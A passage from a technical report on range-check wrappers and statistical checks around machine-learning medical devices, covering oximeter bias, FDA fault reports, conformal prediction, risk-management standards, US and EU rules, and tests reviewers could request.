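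The physical limits of 0 and 100% can't catch a reading of 94% when the true value is 86%. To stop every such error, a wrapper would have to withhold all readings from 92% to 96%. In the Michigan data, that would mean withholding 3,527 readings to stop 187 bad ones, so about 95% of the refusals would be unnecessary.

The average error can also hide the problem, because errors in readings from patients with dark skin barely affect it when the test group contains few of them. A learned model that estimates saturation could have the same bias if most of its training data came from patients with light skin. Developers have to compare the device's readings with blood sample measurements separately for each range of skin tones to detect it.

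The FDA has recommended since 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters* describes an analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contain any of 17 search terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Manufacturers may have done tests that don't appear in the summaries, and a summary can mention skin colour without describing an adequate test.

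In January 2025, the FDA proposed new recommendations for such tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. They were still a draft in April 2026 and would not be binding even if finalized. The FDA expects that some oximeters on the market already meet the proposed criteria. If a manufacturer has clinical data showing comparable performance across skin tones and changes only the label, the FDA intends to review the updated label within 30 days. The draft does not apply to wellness products that the FDA doesn't review, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

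### Reports of faults in machine-learning devices

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Between January 2015 and October 2021, it received at least 266 reports about 25 medical devices that use machine learning. They fall into these groups:

| Main problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 |
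| The software returned a wrong result or malfunctioned | 28 |
| The user made an error in settings, positioning or another task | 11 |
| Someone used the device for a purpose it isn't meant for | 7 |
| Other or unclassified | 2 |

Most of the reports in the largest group describe mechanical failures, such as scans that stopped halfway or parts that broke. When a failure produces no measurement, a range check has no value to test. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of all 266 reports, so the share of reports in each group is weak evidence about other devices.

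A safety wrapper could help with some of the faulty data and wrong results. Of the 28 software reports, 25 concern wrong results, including inaccurate bladder volumes, heart rates and insulin doses. But one describes an error that no limit would catch, because the device's results and those of a second analysis were all within the possible range. The device estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery reduces the pressure of the blood flowing through it. The result is a ratio between 0 and 1, and doctors commonly treat 0.80 or less as a sign of a significant narrowing. After a patient's heart attack, the device returned 0.83 and 0.92 for two measurements. The second analysis returned less than 0.50 for one and 0.74 for the other, and the patient had an emergency procedure to open the artery.

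Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 reported cases of user error or wrong use, about four times the rate for device problems (33 of 248). Five people were having a heart attack when a home ECG device reported a normal heart rhythm, and at least one of them delayed seeking care because of it. The device can detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and a person can have a normal rhythm during a heart attack. The result may therefore have been correct, and checking it more strictly would not have helped.

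The database probably underrepresents errors that stay inside the limits. A sonographer who sees a head circumference of 1,450 mm knows that something went wrong and can report it. If the device measures the abdomen by mistake and gives a head circumference of 284 mm, nobody has a reason to file a report unless another measurement contradicts it.

### Statistical checks on the image and the model

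Supporters of statistical checks can reply that these errors are undetectable only when the wrapper receives nothing but a number. A program that also examines the image could detect that it shows an abdomen. Developers can choose from several such checks, which address different errors in the table at the start of this section.

An image-quality gate checks whether an image is good enough to measure. For a fetal head, the gate might be a second network that checks for a complete skull and the landmarks of the correct cross-section. It should reject many images that are blurred or show the abdomen instead. It can't detect a good image from the wrong patient, or a wrong pixel scale in the file, since the scale doesn't change the pixels it examines.

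A gate also rejects good images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unusable, and the gate rejects 90% of those and 5% of the good ones. It then rejects 90 unusable images and 495 good ones. That may be acceptable for an ultrasound scan, because the sonographer can move the probe and try again within seconds. It would be worse for a device that measures once from a stored image.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs test whether an image resembles the training data. A common method takes the features h(x) that the network computes from the image and measures their distance from the average training image:

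d² = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Here μ is the average of the features over the training images, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A difference from μ increases d more if the training images vary little in that direction. The device refuses the image if d exceeds a threshold.

If the developer sets the threshold so that 99% of ordinary images pass, the detector rejects about 1% of ordinary images. The developer can't derive a similar rate for unfamiliar images from the threshold, because nobody can list all the ways an image can be unfamiliar. Some unfamiliar images may produce features close to the average and therefore pass. The detector may also reject an image of the head of a fetus with hydrocephalus if the network was trained on healthy fetuses. But an image from a scanner with the wrong scale setting can look entirely familiar and pass.

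Refusal when uncertain uses the model's own estimate of its error, such as the spread among several outlines of the same head. The developer decides how many scans the device may refuse, and the device refuses the most uncertain ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 measurements are wrong and 60 of them are among the 500 with the largest spread. If the device refuses those 500, the share of wrong values among the rest falls from 1% to 0.42%. This is a much larger improvement than the ±3 SD limits gave for errors of 20 mm, but the device also refuses 440 correct measurements. The method also assumes that wrong measurements tend to have a larger spread. This assumption fails for a scale error of 10%, because every outline becomes 10% longer and the outlines still agree closely.

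Statistical checks can raise the detection rate, sometimes by a lot, but the developer has to measure the improvement. A second network trained on the same images may fail on the same patients as the first. For catching images from the wrong patient, ordinary code is likely to be more useful than any of these methods, because it can compare the patient number and time stored with the image against those of the current examination.

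### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single number into an interval that contains the true value at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. It works with any model and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. The simplest version needs a set of calibration images that were not used to train the model and whose true measurements are known.

For each of n calibration images, the developer calculates the size of the error, |t − f(x)|, where t is the true value and f(x) the model's output. The developer then sorts these errors and picks the one at position k, which is (n + 1) × 0.9 rounded up. If this error is q, the interval for a new patient is

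f(x) − q to f(x) + q

With 99 calibration images, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 mm and the model returns 300 mm for a new patient, the interval is 296 to 304 mm.

The proof assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, so that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100 (or more, if some errors are equal). In that case it is no larger than q, and the interval contains the true value.

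Unlike the wrapper's guarantee, the 90% guarantee is about the true measurement. Knowing that a head measures 296 to 304 mm in nine cases out of ten is more useful than knowing that the number on the screen lies between 252 and 351 mm. But the wrapper's guarantee applies to every input, including unfamiliar and altered ones, while the 90% is an average over patients.

A method can achieve its guaranteed average coverage and still fail for one group of patients. Suppose 95% of patients are healthy and the interval contains the true value for 94% of them. The other 5% have unusually shaped heads, and the interval contains the true value for only 14% of them. The overall rate is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%, which is the guaranteed rate. The same could happen with an oximeter that is less accurate on dark skin.

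Developers can calibrate separately for each group only if they have identified the group, know which patients belong to it, and have enough data. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration patients per group, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, the required position k is beyond the end of the list, and the method can only return an infinitely wide interval. For a rare malformation, even 99 patients may be hard to find.

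The 90% coverage rate also doesn't apply to patients a doctor selects because of their result. Suppose a model measures 10,000 fetal heads and its intervals contain the true value for 99.9% of them. The 10 misses are all average-sized heads that the model measured as more than 3 SD below average. If another 10 fetuses really have heads that small, a doctor who follows up all 20 low readings will find that half of their intervals are wrong.

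The intervals' guarantee also fails without warning if new patients or scanners differ from those in the calibration set. If a scanner reads 10% too high, a 300 mm head measures about 330 mm, with an interval of 326 to 334 mm. Nearly every interval from this scanner will miss the true value. The 330 mm reading is within the limits, so the wrapper's guarantee still holds, but the error goes undetected.

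### Cutting the interval down to the allowed set

A device can combine the two methods by removing the part of the interval that lies outside C. For example, if the model returns an oxygen saturation of 98% and q is 4 percentage points, the interval runs from 94% to 102%, and the device can show 94% to 100%.

Shortening the original interval I to the part it shares with C loses no coverage if the true value always lies in C. Under that condition, the true value is in the shared part exactly when it is in I.

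Physiological limits can exclude a patient's true value. Cutting a prediction interval to these limits lowers its coverage by at most the share of patients whose true values lie outside them. If 2% of a clinic's patients have head sizes beyond ±5 SD, cutting a 90% interval at ±5 SD could reduce its coverage to 88%. The additional misses would all be patients with extreme head sizes, so it is safer to cut the interval using only physical limits.

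Cutting the interval down to the allowed set sometimes leaves nothing. If the model returns 1,450 mm and q is 4 mm, no part of the interval lies below the cap of 472 mm. The device should then withhold the measurement, because the interval must have missed the true value if the cap is correct. If the allowed set comes from a growth standard, an empty result can also mean that the patient is unusual.

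Applying the wrapper during calibration can also make the intervals much narrower. Suppose the model is within 6 mm of the truth on 990 of 1,000 calibration images and returns more than 1,000 mm on the other 10. For a 99.5% interval, the developer needs the 996th smallest error, which comes from one of those 10 images, so the interval would extend more than 600 mm in each direction. If the wrapper first removes the 10 impossible values, the developer needs the 987th smallest of the remaining 990 errors, which is at most 6 mm.

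The interval is then valid at 99.5% for released values, as long as the device applies the same limits to new patients and those patients resemble the ones in the calibration set. The wrapper's decision must also not depend on the true value, and it doesn't, because the wrapper uses only the model's input and output. If the 10 bad readings had instead been abdomen measurements of about 284 mm, the wrapper would have released them all. Those more than 6 mm from the true head size would have stayed among the calibration errors, and the interval would have had to be wider to allow for them.

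## How standards and regulators treat the wrapper

Before selling a device, a manufacturer must document what could go wrong and what the design does about each danger. Most do this in a risk file that follows ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. The wrapper appears in this file as one of the device's risk controls.

### The wrapper in the risk file

A head circumference that nobody would believe can still do harm if another calculation uses it. One of the Hadlock formulas estimates fetal weight in grams from the head circumference (HC), the abdominal circumference (AC) and the length of the thigh bone (FL), all in centimetres:

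log₁₀(weight) = 1.326 + 0.0107·HC + 0.0438·AC + 0.158·FL − 0.00326·AC·FL

For a fetus with average measurements at 33 weeks, this gives about 1,970 g. If the model returns a head circumference of 500 mm instead of 301.5 mm, the formula gives about 3,200 g, an ordinary weight for a newborn at term. An obstetrician who sees only the weight might conclude that the pregnancy is further along than it is. The risk file could describe this case as follows:

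| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A wrong head circumference |
| Sequence of events | The model outlines too large a region and returns 500 mm, and the weight formula uses it |
| Hazardous situation | An obstetrician plans the birth using a weight of 3,200 g |
| Harm | A premature baby with breathing problems |
| Control | The wrapper withholds any value above 472 mm before other code can use it |
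| Proof that the control exists | A test in which 500 mm produces a failure message and no weight |
| Proof that it works | The share of the model's wrong values that the wrapper stops |
| Remaining risk | Wrong values inside the limits, such as an abdomen of 284 mm |
| New risk | The wrapper refuses a correct value, and nobody measures the head in time |

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that a risk control has been implemented and that it is effective. Implementation is much easier to verify. A wrapper with limits at ±3 SD can pass every software test and still miss 83% of 20 mm errors.

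The manufacturer also has to weigh the new risk from refusals against the risk the wrapper reduces. In the earlier example, limits at ±3 SD stopped 10 gross errors and 27 correct values. If the possible harm is equally serious, the wrapper lowers the total risk only if a refusal is less than about 27% (10/37) as likely to cause harm as a gross error. When a sonographer can immediately measure the head by hand, the risk from a refusal should be far below that threshold. A patient at home has no such alternative, and the glucose meter recalls show that an unclear error message can lead to harm.

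### Design first, then protection, then instructions

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, then adds protective measures, and only then relies on information for users. A wrapper is a protective measure. An instruction in the manual to compare every reading with a growth chart is information for users, the weakest of the three controls.

A network that ends in a scaled sigmoid cannot return an impossible number, but it can still return a wrong measurement, which is the hazard in the file. Because it can turn an obvious error into a believable one, it is a poor example of the first group, safe design. A better example is a scanner that passes the pixel scale directly to the measuring software, so that no user can enter it wrongly.

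Engineers outside medicine use almost the same order. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), takes this order from the IEC 61508 series, which covers safety-related electronics in general. The technical report places functional safety, which deals with automatic safety functions, in the second step.

### ISO/TS 24971-2 and machine learning

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). According to its final draft (ISO, 2026), the guide neither creates a new process nor expands the requirements of ISO 14971.

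The guide's main addition, which NSF considers its most useful part, is a 15-row table that links problems such as overfitting, bias and too much trust in the device to sequences of events, harms and possible controls. The guide also describes six levels of autonomy and treats planned retraining separately from continued learning during use. ISO recommends that the people managing the risks have a mix of skills, including software validation, algorithm testing and knowledge of the clinical workflow. Building a wrapper requires all three, because a programmer may not know that a head circumference of 460 mm can be real.

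ISO also separates a device's acceptance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. The model described earlier that returned 1,450 mm for one head in 1,000 would meet a 5 mm target for mean error, but the manufacturer would still have to deal with the impossible value.

The guide does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF finds this boundary hard to draw, for example when a manufacturer uses a foundation model (a large network trained for many purposes) as a classifier. The guide probably applies to SonoBase, the ultrasound foundation model, because it outlines structures in an image rather than generating text or pictures. SonoBase's manufacturer would have to argue this in the risk file.

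NSF's other main criticism is that the guide helps manufacturers identify hazards but rarely helps quantify them. The guide mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's performance, but doesn't explain how to choose them. A manufacturer that chooses limits at ±5 SD over ±3 SD still has to justify the choice with its own figures for errors caught and correct values rejected.

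### Software classes and separation under IEC 62304

IEC 62304 is the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, defines three safety classes. Class C covers software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B covers software that could cause a lesser injury, and class A covers software that poses no unacceptable risk. Higher classes require more documentation and testing.

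To assign the software's safety class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, and may take into account only controls outside the software system. A wrapper in the same app as the model is part of that system, so it can't lower the app's class, however reliable it is. A check in independent software on its own processor may count as external. A check on a hospital's platform may also count, but only if the manufacturer can be sure that every hospital uses the check.

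Even an external check lowers the software's safety class only if it removes the risk of serious injury. A range check passes an abdomen measured as a head, so if that mistake could seriously injure someone, the software stays in class C. External limits help more when every permitted value is harmless. For example, if an independent circuit stops a drug pump before the dose can cause serious injury, and too little of the drug isn't dangerous either, the pump's software could move from class C to class B.

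Each part of a software system normally takes the system's class. The manufacturer can assign a part a lower class if it documents the reasons and shows that the parts are separate enough, for example by running them on different processors with no shared resources. Separation mainly protects the wrapper from the model. If both use the same memory, a fault in the model's code could overwrite the wrapper's upper limit of 472 mm with 4,720 mm.

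The FDA decides how much documentation to ask for based on the harm a device could cause. Under its 2023 guidance on device software, manufacturers judge that harm as if the device had no risk controls, so adding an external check does not reduce the documentation.

### Three architectures in TR 5469

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned model. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, in 2024.

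In the first pattern, a monitor watches the model and switches to a simpler backup without AI when it detects a problem. The backup can also be a "failsafe null action", such as turning the power off. A fetal scanner that withholds the value and prompts the sonographer to place calipers follows this pattern. The monitor may also be a learned model, but the developers then have to justify how independent it is of the model it watches.

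In the second, a supervisor keeps the model's output within safe limits. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. According to the report, simple limits can restrict a model so much that the system merely imitates the limiter and loses the benefit of the model. In a measuring device, for example, clamping at ±0.5 SD would replace about 62% of a perfect model's measurements with one of the two limits, so the device would mostly report values set by the growth chart.

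The report also cautions that output limits based only on the current input are usually unsuitable for systems that respond with a delay. A drug controller is such a system, because the drug's concentration in the blood keeps rising for a while after the dose. The fetal scanner doesn't have this problem, because the displayed measurement doesn't affect the size of the head.

The third architecture combines the answers of several models, for example by a vote. If three networks return 298, 301 and 1,450 mm, the device can take the middle value, 301 mm. If each network fails once in 1,000 scans and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same scan about three times in a million. To make shared failures less likely, the report suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Networks that all read the same wrong pixel scale will still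 return the same wrong length.

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented the voting design as the choice for cases with neither known limits nor a backup. The published report is less strict and lets developers combine limits, a backup and voting. A head measurement has both known limits and a manual backup, so a second and third network would add to the wrapper rather than replace it.

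TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1 as a project that will contain requirements, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Both parts cover wrappers, meaning conventional safety functions around an AI system. Part 3, which will contain examples, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

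### Rules in the United States

The FDA's binding quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, a quality management standard, since February 2, 2026. ISO 13485 requires documented risk management but doesn't require manufacturers to use ISO 14971. The FDA can also set binding conditions for a specific type of device, as it did for Delivery Date AI.

FDA's general guidance on AI is nonbinding and still in draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage risk over a device's life. In July 2026 it was still marked "Not for implementation". The final version was on the B-list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, meaning the agency would publish it only if resources allowed. On October 2, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported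 that AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities, this time for fiscal 2027.

The FDA issued its final guidance on planned changes to AI devices on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review. A manufacturer can include a plan in its application that describes future changes to a model and the tests each new version must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. The plan could include a minimum detection rate for the wrapper and a maximum rate of false rejections.

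FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that FDA's paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA paper proposes assessing such devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, because nobody can test every open-ended input. A wrapper that checks a single number is much easier to test.

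### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, and it requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through safe design, then through protective measures, including alarms, and then through safety information. Measuring devices must be accurate enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of that accuracy. The device must also have suitable means to reduce, as far as possible, the risk from a single fault in its electronics or software. A manufacturer that complies with the European edition of ISO 14971 is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the regulation.

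The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

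These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

| Text | Force in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding |
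| US quality regulation | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but applies to medical devices only from August 2, 2028 |
| ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 | Voluntary standards that regulators widely accept |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 and TR 5469 | Published guidance |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, not binding |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft when last checked in July 2026, not binding |
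| TS 22440 | In development |

None of these texts requires a manufacturer to put hard limits on a learned model's output, though some come close. IEC 62304 gives ranges and limits as examples of what a manufacturer can specify for a program's inputs and outputs, but specifying a limit doesn't mean the device checks it at every measurement. A recital in the AI Act, which explains the law without creating duties, mentions systems that stop safely when they operate "outside certain predetermined boundaries". The FDA's guidance on home glucose meters recommends testing the error codes for readings outside the measuring range, but it isn't binding either.

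A manufacturer could therefore leave out the wrapper and rely on other controls. Omitting checks on physical limits would be hard to defend in Europe, where manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Checking a correct physical limit takes almost no computation and causes no false rejections. The case for checking physiological limits is weaker.

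### Tests a reviewer could ask for

The obvious first test uses values at each limit and just beyond it. For the fetus at 33 weeks, the code shown earlier has hard limits of 0 and 472 mm and usual limits of 252 and 351 mm. In 32-bit floating point, the next value above 472 is about 472.00003.

| Value given to the wrapper (mm) | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 252 and 351 | Shown |
| 251.99998 and 351.00003 | Shown with a warning |
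| 472 | Shown with a warning |
| 472.00003 and 1,450 | Withheld |
| The largest number below 0 | Withheld |
| NaN and both infinities | Withheld |

A test with exactly 0 would show that the lower limit is too low, because the code displays 0 mm with a warning even though no head has a circumference of zero. If the device stores separate growth limits for each of 183 days, testing three values at each day's two limits takes 1,098 tests, which a computer can run in well under a second. A formal proof can cover the comparisons for all numbers, but the tests also check the stored table and the compiled program.

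In fault injection, testers deliberately break part of the device and check what it outputs. They can remove the gestational age, double the pixel scale, swap two patients' records or stop the model halfway through a measurement. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also suggests altering individual weights in a network to imitate hardware faults. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes the weight by 0.00000006. The wrapper will often stop the absurd output that the first fault produces, and the second will usually make no visible difference. Faults between these extremes can produce wrong values within the wrapper's limits, so testers should record how often that happens. They should also check the screen, the stored record and the exported data, because the Verio Pro+ meter displayed correct values but stored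 wrong ones.

To estimate how often the wrapper rejects correct measurements, the manufacturer needs correct measurements from many patients, including those with unusual anatomy. If the wrapper rejects none of 3,000 correct measurements, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for patients like those in the test. If only two fetuses in the test had hydrocephalus, the manufacturer would still know little about the rate for fetuses with that condition.

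Once the device is in use, a reviewer can ask how often the wrapper refuses a measurement. Suppose the normal rate is 1 in 1,000 scans. A hospital that does 1,000 scans a month would expect one refusal a month, and would see five or more by chance in only about 0.4% of months, so five refusals are a good reason to investigate. A month with no refusals would be unremarkable, since 37% of months would have none, but a year without any would suggest that the check isn't running. The device can test this directly by sending the wrapper an impossible value at every start and confirming that the wrapper refuses it.

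Each log entry should include the versions of the model, the wrapper and the limits. Otherwise, the manufacturer can't tell whether a rise in refusals came from new scanners or from a recent update.

A change to the model does not alter what the wrapper's code does, but it may alter the share of errors the wrapper catches. Suppose the old model made 100 errors in 10,000 scans, and the wrapper caught the 60 that were outside its limits. If the new model makes 50 errors in 10,000 scans and only 5 are outside the limits, the device releases 45 wrong values instead of 40, even though the model makes half as many errors. After a change to a limit, the manufacturer has to repeat the boundary tests and recount how many correct values the wrapper refuses.
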